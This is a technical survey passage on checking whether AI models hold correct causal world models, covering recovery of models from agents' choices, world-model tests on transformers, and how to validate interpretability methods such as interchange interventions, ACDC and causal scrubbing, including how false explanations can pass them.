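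A program can run this test by starting at p = 0.5, where the agent with the faulty model takes the ticket and the agent with the true model takes the money, and halving the remaining range with each question. It needs ten questions to find the switching point to within 0.001. A second ticket, for a package that somebody puts on another shelf, has a switching point of 0.16 under the faulty model and 0.40 under the true one. The gap between the two tickets' switching points reveals the false arrow.

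The offer has to be about an intervention, and the agent has to understand it that way. If the staff put the package on a red shelf in the usual course of work, both agents switch at 0.64, and both are right to. An agent with the true model that takes the offer to be about this ordinary case will appear to have the faulty model. The bets also show only what the agent believes, not whether the belief is correct.

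### What choices under changed conditions reveal

Richens and Everitt (*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, 2024) prove that the choices of a sufficiently good agent reveal the causal model of its environment. Their agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and its utility depends on the decision and the environment. Somebody then changes the environment and tells the agent what changed, and the agent must decide again without retraining.

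The changes, or distributional shifts, are local interventions. Each one alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, for example by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. Chance may also pick between several interventions, which makes the shift a mixture. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

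- The decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. Predicting whether packages will fall meets this condition, but deciding where to put them doesn't.
- No single policy is best for every possible environment, since an agent with such a policy would not need to know anything about its own.
- The observer knows the utility function and which variables the environment contains, including all common causes.
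- The agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on these variables, even the ones it can't observe.

If δ is zero, one can recover the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that influence the utility from the agent's choices. This holds for almost all decision tasks, except finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much an outcome varies but never its average. If δ is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most proportional to δ, and the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose with low regret.

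The proof works much like the bet. Suppose the agent has to guess whether a package will fall, and gets 1 if it is right. For a package that somebody puts on a red shelf, the best guess is "no fall", because the probability of a fall is 0.40. The observer mixes this intervention with one that makes the other guess better, such as knocking the package off the shelf. If the first happens with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, then

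P(fall) = 0.40q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.6q.

The probability of a fall, 1 − q(1 − P), equals 0.5 when q is about 0.83, so the agent guesses "fall" below that value and "no fall" above it. From this switching point, the observer can solve 1 − q(1 − P) = 0.5 for P, which gives 0.40, without ever seeing a package fall. The same procedure for other shelves also gives 0.40, so shelf colour has no effect on falls. For larger graphs, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards to their causes.

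Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other, and the program had to work out which was the cause from an agent's choices in a single yes-or-no decision under different interventions. Guessing would be right half the time, but the program was right in about 90% of the environments, even when the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two options before any intervention.

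The simulation worked out the best decision from the true environment, then chose at random between the two options if the worse one was within the regret bound. The simulated agents' mistakes were therefore random, whereas an agent with a false arrow in its model, such as one that believes red shelves cause falls, makes the same mistake every time. The experiment shows that the method tolerates noise, but it did not test how the method handles a consistent false belief.

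The theorem also implies that if passive records of two variables aren't enough to determine which causes which, then without extra assumptions, no method of training on those records alone can guarantee good decisions under interventions on both variables.

### Recovering a model from an agent's goals

The 2024 theorem does not cover agents that change their environment, such as a robot that moves packages. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for these agents. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from each other, and that the agent can see which state it is in. They also assume that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and that these probabilities stay the same over time. A world model is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that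 action a in state s leads to state s′, for every s, a and s′.

The agent receives goals such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

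|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.4 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.23 at depth 11 and 0.05 at depth 201. Even with a failure rate of 50%, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 201. An agent that can pursue long goals therefore has to encode fairly accurate probabilities, even if it often fails.

The recovery algorithm uses repeated trials instead of a sure payment. Suppose the robot's goal is to put 100 packages on red shelves, one after another, and it must first press a button to commit to one of two results. The left button means that at most k packages will fall, and the right means that more than k will. The algorithm raises k by one until the robot switches from the right button to the left. If the robot acts on a fall probability of 0.40, it switches at k = 40, and if it acts on 0.64, it switches at k = 64. The algorithm's estimate is (k − ½)/100,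 or 0.395 and 0.635. The algorithm repeats this for every state, action and outcome, and needs no access to the agent's internals and no training data of its own.

Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices for such goals put no limits on the transition probabilities. They show which action is most likely to produce a given result, but not how likely. (The bet on the red shelf gets a number out of immediate choices because the sure payment provides a known amount for comparison.)

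In the experiment, the environment had 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. A simplified version of the algorithm then recovered a model from their choices. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities for some of the settings:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
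|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the algorithm still worked fairly well. Its errors hardly decreased beyond depth 50. A likely reason is that the agents planned with models they had learned from limited experience, and the algorithm was recovering those models, including their mistakes. That would help with fault detection, but the experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because Richens and colleagues measured the errors against the true environment rather than the agents' own models.

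Richens and colleagues suggest that future work could recover world models from existing agents that follow goals of this kind, and use the models to debug the agents' behaviour. A recovered model would show what the agent expects its actions to do, but generally not which way causation runs between two variables that change at the same time, because either direction can produce the same transition probabilities. They conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

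### When the agent is wrong

Both theorems show that an observer can recover the true environment from a competent agent. This limits their use for fault detection, because their guarantees are strongest when the agent's model has few faults. In the guessing game, an agent with the faulty model guesses "fall" for a package that somebody puts on a red shelf. It is right 40% of the time, when it could be right 60%. Its regret is therefore 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the theorem's guarantee about the model an observer would recover is correspondingly weaker.

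By the 2024 theorem, low regret under every shift implies a nearly correct model, so an agent whose choices encode a badly wrong model must have high regret under at least one shift. A program could search for such shifts, but to measure the regret it would need to know what happens under each shift it tests.

The other approach is to recover the agent's own model, right or wrong, and compare it with the world afterwards. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm can do this under a different assumption, that the agent is competent according to its own model M. For every goal, its policy's probability of success according to M must be at least 1 − δ times the highest that M allows. The algorithm then returns M, with the same error bound as before. The observer must assume that the agent has such a model and acts consistently on it, and must know what the agent is trying to achieve.

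Interpreting the warehouse bets depends on knowing the agent's goal. Suppose an agent is risk-averse and values a payment of p at √p. A ticket that pays 1 with probability P is then worth P to it, so it switches when √p = P, or p = P².

| Agent | Switching point, red shelf | Switching point, other shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, true model | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Risk-neutral, faulty model | 0.64 | 0.16 |
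| Risk-averse, true model | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Risk-averse, faulty model | 0.41 | 0.03 |

A program that tests only the red shelf and assumes risk neutrality will miss the fault in the risk-averse agent with the faulty model, because that agent's switching point is almost exactly right. It will also wrongly flag the risk-averse agent with the true model. Comparing the two shelves is more reliable, because an agent that cares only about money and thinks shelf colour makes no difference will switch at the same point for both, whatever its attitude to risk. Finding a false arrow can therefore require less knowledge of the agent's goal than finding the exact probabilities.

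Additional bets can also test the assumption about the goal. For a risk-neutral agent with consistent beliefs, the switching points for "falls" and "does not fall" add up to 1. For the risk-averse agent with the faulty model, they are 0.41 and 0.13 on the red shelf. From the sum of 0.54, the observer can tell that the agent's beliefs are inconsistent or that the assumption about its goal is wrong, but not which.

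Poor planning can also look like a false belief. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly, and that methods for reading internal activations might find it. Another risk is finding a model where none exists. A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage assigns beliefs and a utility function to anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules. Richens and colleagues object that it may be possible to assign both in this way even to an agent that acts at random, which need not have learned anything.

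### Street maps implied by taxi routes

Many networks predict the next item in a sequence and don't pursue goals, so there are no choices between bets to observe. Vafa, Chen and colleagues test such networks in worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They say a network has recovered the world if, from every state, it allows exactly the sequences that are possible there.

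Checking only the next step can miss large errors, because two states may allow the same next steps but different later ones. In one Connect-4 example, two boards have the same legal next moves, and it takes at least four moves to tell them apart. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations in two ways. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are possible after one but not the other. The random Connect-4 program identifies none of these distinguishing continuations, even though its next moves are nearly always legal.

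The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues converted the rides into turn-by-turn directions and trained transformers to predict the next direction. Each training set contained shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, or random walks. The transformers predicted valid turns nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their activations also seemed to encode the current location.

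But the two tests showed that the networks had not come close to recovering the street map. When the researchers reconstructed the map each network's routes implied, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. These false streets did little harm on ordinary routes, much like the false arrow in the warehouse before anybody moves a shelf. Route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours, which work like interventions because they force the route away from the path the network would have taken.

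A program can run both tests using only the network's outputs and the true rules, which serve as the standard of correctness and are available for a street map or a board game. Networks give almost every sequence some small probability, so the tester has to set a threshold below which a step counts as impossible. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with different thresholds to see how much this choice mattered.

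### Does a network that predicts orbits know about gravity?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test world models by examining how a network learns something new. A learner that generalises from a few examples relies on assumptions about how the world works, which are called its inductive bias. In their inductive bias probe, they repeatedly train a network on small artificial data sets that fit a proposed world model and examine its predictions for other inputs.

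For a simple case, suppose a network has learned to predict warehouse logs, and the proposed world model says that all that matters is whether the dock is busy or quiet. The tester gives each of the two states a random label, 0 or 1, trains the network on a few labelled logs, and asks it to label others. It does this many times with new labels. The probe then computes two scores:

- R-IB = P(same prediction | two inputs in the same state)
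- D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | two inputs in different states)

A low R-IB means the network separates logs that the proposed model treats as equivalent, and a low D-IB means it merges states that the model keeps apart. Both measures are necessary, because a network that always gives the same answer has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. For continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, the probe measures how well the prediction for one input can be inferred from the prediction for another. It then compares the result with that of an "oracle", a learner that is given the true state and the same small data sets.

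Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to planetary motion. They simulated planets orbiting a sun according to Newton's laws, with starting conditions chosen to produce orbits like those of known exoplanets, and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits in the 17th century, using ellipses. Newton's laws also describe the force behind the motion, so they can be used to work out what would happen if, say, a rocket pushed a planet off course.

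The transformer did not generalise as Newton's laws would suggest. The researchers trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point, but it predicted the force at other points poorly. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity that its predictions implied. The resulting formulas made no physical sense and differed depending on which solar systems the data came from.

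Poor results after further training don't prove that the knowledge was missing, because the training may have failed to use it. The oracle shows how much a learner given the true state can get from the same data, but that learner doesn't have to find the state inside a neural network first. Networks with higher probe scores also did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the world model, which is better evidence that the probe measures something useful.

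Such tests can give conflicting results, as they have for networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In one study, researchers changed a network's internal record of the board, and its predictions changed to match. Richens and Everitt cite this as a sign that the network uses something much like a causal model. But when Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to Othello networks, the networks generalised according to which moves were legal next rather than the whole board. Both findings could be right if a network uses its record of the board to predict moves but doesn't rely on it when learning a new task.

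Nobody knew why the orbit networks had failed to learn Newtonian forces. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), looks for the reason in the transformer's inductive biases. Too little data is not an obvious explanation, since even a transformer the size of GPT-2 failed after training on 20 billion tokens.

The shifting laws of gravity are also a problem for recovering an agent's own model. The algorithm of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent bases all of its choices on a single model M. If an agent used one rule for some solar systems and a different rule for others, there might be no such M, and the model the algorithm returned would depend on which queries it used.

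## Checking whether a causal explanation of a network is true

A system's behaviour alone often doesn't reveal which model it uses, or whether it uses a single model. A fault detector can examine the network's internals instead, but it then relies on an explanation of what the parts do. If that explanation is false, the detector may report a nonexistent fault or miss a real one. Researchers can test an explanation by intervening on the network, but false explanations can pass these tests.

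### Interchange interventions

An example from the Stanford AI Lab is a small network that correctly adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two inputs to get a partial sum S1, keeps the third input separate, and then adds it to S1. The network has three hidden units, L1, L2 and L3, and the analyst suspects that L3 holds S1.

The analyst picks two inputs, [1, 3, 5] and [4, 5, 6]. In the hypothesised algorithm, the first gives S1 = 4 and a total of 9, and the second gives S1 = 9 and a total of 15. If the analyst runs the algorithm on [1, 3, 5] but sets S1 to 9, its value from the second input, the total becomes 9 + 5 = 14. The analyst then runs the network on [1, 3, 5] but replaces L3's activation with the one from [4, 5, 6]. An output of 14 is evidence that L3 plays the role of S1. This test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the analyst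 uses an algorithm to predict the result.

If L3 actually held the sum of the last two inputs, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12, which refutes the hypothesis. But some pairs can't tell the two apart. With [2, 5, 6] in place of [4, 5, 6], both possibilities lead to 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs and compute the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree:

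IIA = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[N(bᵢ; L ← L(sᵢ)) = A(bᵢ; V ← V(sᵢ))].

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, and n is the number of pairs. The network and the algorithm both run on the base input bᵢ, but the part L of the network and the variable V of the algorithm take the values they would have on the source input sᵢ. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If L3 holds the sum of the last two inputs, the hypothesis about S1 has an IIA of about 7% on random digits, even though the network gets every ordinary sum right.

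An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. Which interventions correspond depends on an alignment, which specifies the part of the network that stands for each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable. In the strictest version, called constructive abstraction, each variable has its own group of neurons, the groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group.

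Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually allow a change of coordinates before intervening. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this an alignment map. An intervention converts the activations into the new coordinates, replaces some of them with the source input's values, and converts the result back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn a map that makes the network's outputs after these replacements match the algorithm's. Because DAS trains the map to pass the test, the test has to use pairs of inputs that weren't used in training.

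### How ACDC finds a circuit

DAS searches a network for an algorithm chosen in advance. Circuit discovery instead searches for the part of the network responsible for a chosen behaviour, and researchers interpret that part later. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this second kind of search.

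One of their examples is a behaviour of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", it continues with a two-digit number above 17. A person first collects prompts of this kind, as well as corrupted prompts that don't favour any particular number. The person also decides which units to study, such as attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words), and sets a threshold τ. ACDC then works as follows:

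1. It starts with the graph of all connections between the units and goes through the units from the output back to the input.
2. For each connection into a unit, it replaces the value that passes along the connection with the value from a corrupted prompt.
3. It measures how far the output probabilities are now from those of the intact network, using a standard measure called the KL divergence.
4. If the replacement increases this distance by less than τ, ACDC removes the connection for good. Otherwise it keeps it.
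5. When it has tried every connection, what remains is the circuit.

For the war example, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five component types they had identified.

ACDC's result depends on choices made beforehand. Two of the test networks were tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known exactly. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with values from corrupted inputs. In another case, the order in which it tested connections changed the result. This can happen when two connections carry the same information, because ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then keeps the other.

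### How causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents a way to test a hypothesis about what the parts of a circuit compute. The tester makes every replacement inside the network that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, then checks whether the network still performs as well.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and must determine whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second, unit D combines the two answers, and unit C doesn't matter. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is true, A's activation on one of these inputs can therefore replace its activation on the other, and C's activation can come from any input. B's activations can't be swapped between these two inputs, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.

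The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as possible at once. It picks a random reference input and starts at the output. For each unit that matters according to the hypothesis, it picks another random input on which the unit should represent the same value. For each unit that supposedly doesn't matter, it picks any random input. It repeats this for the units that feed into these, back to the inputs, and then computes the output. Finally, it averages the network's performance over many reference inputs.

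Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced. The first claim was that only three attention heads pass important information directly to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The network kept 93% of its performance under the replacements that this claim allows. This fell to 88% when a claim about how the first two heads get their information was added, to 84% when one about the third head was added instead, and to 72% when both were added. The claims were therefore roughly right but incomplete.

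A score is hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis is. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements and so have more opportunities to fail. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single unit allows no replacements, so it gets a perfect score.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests causal scrubbing on artificial graphs with known right answers. One graph adds four digits in a particular order, and the 24 hypotheses were the 24 possible orders. Causal scrubbing worked well here, and hypotheses with more wrong steps had greater loss. But if a hypothesis treats a procedure as a single step, causal scrubbing can't distinguish that procedure from another that always gives the same output. For example, the hypothesis that part of a network sorts a list passes whichever sorting algorithm that part uses.

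Causal scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that gets the model's outputs wrong. Suppose the task is XOR, which means returning 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and a faulty model always returns the first bit. It is right on half of the four inputs. A false hypothesis says that the model returns the second bit, so causal scrubbing replaces the first bit at random. The scrubbed model is still right half the time on average, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. But the two models behave differently on individual inputs. On 01, the original is wrong, while the scrubbed one is right half the time, and improvements like this cancel out the losses on other inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* therefore recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs instead of the average. It also warns that such cancellation is more likely when the model does badly at its task, which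 is a drawback when using the method on faulty models.

### What is automatic and what isn't

All of these methods automate the experiments. People still decide most of what the experiments are about.

| Method | A person supplies | A program does |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | The algorithm, the layer, the number of dimensions to swap and the type of map | Learns the map and computes the IIA |
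| ACDC | The behaviour, both sets of prompts, the units, the measure and the threshold | Finds the connections in the circuit |
| Causal scrubbing | The hypothesis and the units that correspond to its parts | Makes the replacements and measures performance |

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports that there was still no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field from later that year, concludes that circuits often fail to generalise to new inputs and can change with minor details of the experiment.

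A benchmark can show which methods work only if the right answer is known. Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC partly against circuits that people had found by hand, which may be incomplete. Compiled networks avoid this problem, but they are small and may not resemble trained ones. MIB, a 2025 benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, includes two-digit addition in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, along with an algorithm that a model could plausibly use for it. Llama may not use this algorithm, however, and in 2026 the task became an example of how a false explanation can pass.

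### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could list all or nearly all of the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with their activations, which gives about 45,500 interpretations in total.

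They also went in the other direction and tested two algorithms with interchange interventions:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (not A and B) or (A and not B)

The two algorithms both compute XOR, but through different intermediate steps. Each reached an IIA of 100%, and together they did so in 159 different places in the network. If the specification had called for the first algorithm, an engineer who tested only that one would have concluded that the network used the intended mechanism. Another engineer could have found equally strong evidence that it used the second.

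As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates, so a network that has to do more with its neurons may have fewer rival interpretations. Nobody can list every interpretation of a large language model, but in a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

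Some of the circuits may differ only by a neuron that hardly matters, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations did not single one out. Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Whether the objection matters therefore depends on what the explanation is for. Somebody who only wants to know how an output will change can use any explanation that predicts it correctly. Rival explanations do matter when the claim is that the network reaches its answers by the wrong route, because that claim is about the mechanism itself.

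### Mappings that do the work themselves

Interchange interventions are less informative when the alignment map is less restricted. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The two most important assumptions are that each hidden layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for each possible output, every hidden layer has some state that produces it. The others are that the set of possible inputs is countable and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

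Roughly, a complicated enough map can do the computation itself. It can identify both inputs from the swapped coordinates, compute what the algorithm would return, and convert back to a hidden state that makes the network return the same output. The network's output then matches the algorithm's on every pair of inputs, whatever the network normally does between input and output.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. One experiment used prompts in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a non-linear map, the algorithm reached an IIA of about 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, a powerful map worked almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the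 task at around step 3,000.

These maps worked on new prompts, but their IIA was low when the test prompts used names that hadn't occurred in training. One safeguard is therefore to test on different kinds of input. Another is to allow only linear maps, which approached a perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues recommend this if there is reason to believe that the network encodes the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this assumption some support, since it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks have clearly non-linear representations, and researchers who search mostly with linear maps would find few of these even if many existed.

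Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network, one that differs between inputs and one that changes the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

Carrying the one in addition is an example. Let c be 1 if a sum involves a carry and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose that c is readable from the network's activations but has no effect on the answer. Another direction, t, is normally 0, and the network adds 10t to its answer. An analyst could use the coordinates

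u = c and v = t − c/2, so that t = v + u/2.

For 27 + 64, which involves a carry, u = 1 and v = −1/2. If the analyst replaces u with −1, its value for 18 + 11, then t = −1/2 − 1/2 = −1, and the answer changes from 91 to 81. This is what would happen if u were the network's record of the carry. A swap in the other direction adds 10 to the answer, and a swap between two sums that both involve a carry changes nothing. The IIA is 100%, but the link between c and t exists only in the analyst's coordinates.

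The researchers found such a feature in Llama 3.1 8B. The model gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, but rotations, the maps that DAS normally uses, had failed to locate the carry. Letting the map also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions was enough to locate it. When the researchers removed these two dimensions from the activations, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% when they removed random pairs of dimensions. With random digits, 45% of sums involve a carry, so losing the model's only record of it should have caused far more mistakes. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use these dimensions, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

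They also moved the activations to points all over the two dimensions and recorded the outputs. For subject-verb number agreement, which is a real feature, each input's activations already lay in the region that produces that input's output. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. Both checks are easy to automate, and neither is part of computing the IIA.

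### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that responded. The analysis had tested a large number of locations without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem. They list reports of plausible explanations for networks with random weights, produced by nearly every family of methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction. They also ran 300 film reviews through a language model with random weights. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Even random weights pass on information about the words in a review, so the probe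 could use real information that the model hadn't learned in training.

Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and counting a finding only if the trained network does significantly better. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. It would also catch the non-linear maps above, because they do as well on random networks as on trained ones. It probably wouldn't catch the carry feature, because a network with random weights is unlikely to have a direction that adds 10 to the answer. Méloux and colleagues call the comparison a very low bar. They want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against serious alternatives.

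### Attribution graphs and the cutoff

ACDC reruns the network for every connection it tests. An attribution graph takes much less computation because it uses derivatives to estimate all the influences between features at once. Derivatives describe the effects of small changes, but *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that for one common type of sparse autoencoder, even small changes can have abrupt effects.

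TopK scores every feature, keeps the highest few scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose it keeps two, and the three highest scores are 5, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the features' values change from (5, 3.0, 0) to (5, 0, 2.9), because the third feature takes the second one's place. An attribution graph only includes the features that were active before the intervention, so it predicts (5, 2.8, 0).

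Li tested this on small language models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. Switching off one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. On the main test pair of autoencoders, the graph's prediction was typically off by 74% of the true change. Estimating the new scores and then repeating the selection reduced this error to 12%. With an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, the error was 7.5% even without this step, so the problem depends heavily on the type of autoencoder.

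However, the corrected graph was worse at predicting the model's behaviour. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the autoencoder's description of the activations changes by more than the activations themselves do, and the part that the autoencoder fails to describe offsets the excess. A feature that switches on may therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the network. This is one preprint on small models, and the behavioural test covered a single task. But a detector can easily avoid relying on the estimate by rerunning the network for any connection it plans to report. In most of Li's timings, this was also faster than using the corrected graph.

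### What a detector can conclude

Suppose a detector examines a network that forecasts whether packages will fall in the warehouse, and finds a direction that seems to represent shelf colour. When the detector copies the value along this direction from a package on a shelf of another colour to one on a red shelf, the forecast drops, as a shelf-colour rule predicts. The result matches the rule for 98% of the pairs that the detector didn't use in its search.

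The detector can then report that, for packages like these, changing this part of the network's state changes the forecast in the way the rule predicts. This doesn't yet show that the network normally forecasts falls from shelf colour. If the network used only dock traffic but colour could be read from its activations, a parasite feature could give the same result, and the reported fault would not exist.

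Further tests can support the stronger claim. If the network uses the direction, removing it should make the forecasts for red and other shelves more alike. The same search should fail on a copy of the network with random weights. The simplest test is to change only the shelf colour in the input, because this needs no alignment map. If the forecast stays the same, colour has no overall effect on it for that package, whatever the internal analysis showed.

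An explanation with an IIA well below 100% may still be useful. The network may use the shelf-colour rule for heavy packages and something else for light ones. The detector can then restrict its claim to heavy packages, just as ACDC and causal scrubbing explain behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. It has to test the restricted claim on new packages, however, because with enough ways to divide up the data, some group will fit by chance. The restricted claim also doesn't cover packages outside the group.

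A failed test is also ambiguous, because the alignment may be wrong rather than the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports an experiment in which the IIA for a variable that copied the first input stayed at around 50% even with a non-linear map. The network seemed to contain the information, but the map was probably too small to extract it.

Certifying that a mechanism has no fault is even harder. The XOR network passed perfectly for two different algorithms, so a network that passes for the intended algorithm may also pass for a shortcut. A detector can test for a specific shortcut by using pairs of inputs for which the shortcut and the intended algorithm predict different outcomes, like the pair that gave 14 for one way of adding and 12 for the other. If the intended algorithm predicts nearly all of these outcomes and the shortcut predicts few, with equally restricted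 maps for both, that is good evidence against this shortcut, but other shortcuts have to be tested separately.

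## Deciding which dependencies count as faults

Suppose the detector's tests confirm that the network forecasts falls from shelf colour. Whether this is a fault depends on the standard of correctness, which specifies what the causal structure should be. In the warehouse, an experiment can serve as the standard because the network is supposed to predict what happens when somebody moves a package. But experiments only show which causal relations are true, not which of them a system ought to use.

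A specification can settle whether a dependency is a fault. For example, a bank may rule that its credit model must ignore where applicants live. But specifications usually cover only the few dependencies that somebody thought of. A trusted data set can reveal faults that nobody has listed. If every background occurs equally often with every kind of animal, a classifier that relies on backgrounds will do badly. But this method only reveals reliance on cues that don't predict the right answer in the trusted data set.

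Human judgement can cover cases that nobody foresaw. *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks* (2022) presents a method that extracts the causal graph a network has learned from tabular data and lets experts correct it. The resulting network is guaranteed to conform to the corrected graph, including any mistakes the experts make.

### Wet pavements, snow and nurses

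Counting reliance on anything other than a cause of the answer as a fault gives bad results, although the rule is simple and a program could apply it using only a causal graph.

Somebody who sees a wet pavement and concludes that it is raining relies on an effect of rain. Suppose it rains on 20% of mornings, and the pavement is wet on 95% of rainy mornings and 5% of dry ones. Then

P(rain | wet) = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) = 0.83,

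so the conclusion is reasonable. Doctors reason in the same way from symptoms to diseases. It would be a fault to use this relation to answer a question about an intervention, such as whether hosing down the pavement will make it rain.

A classifier trained on pictures where most wolves are in snow and most dogs are on grass can learn to tell them apart by the background, and so mistake a dog in snow for a wolf. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured the effect of a similar shortcut. They trained one version of an image network on birds with random backgrounds, and another on birds whose backgrounds matched their type in more than 99% of pictures. On test pictures with random backgrounds, the first version was wrong 2.1% of the time and the second 18.2%.

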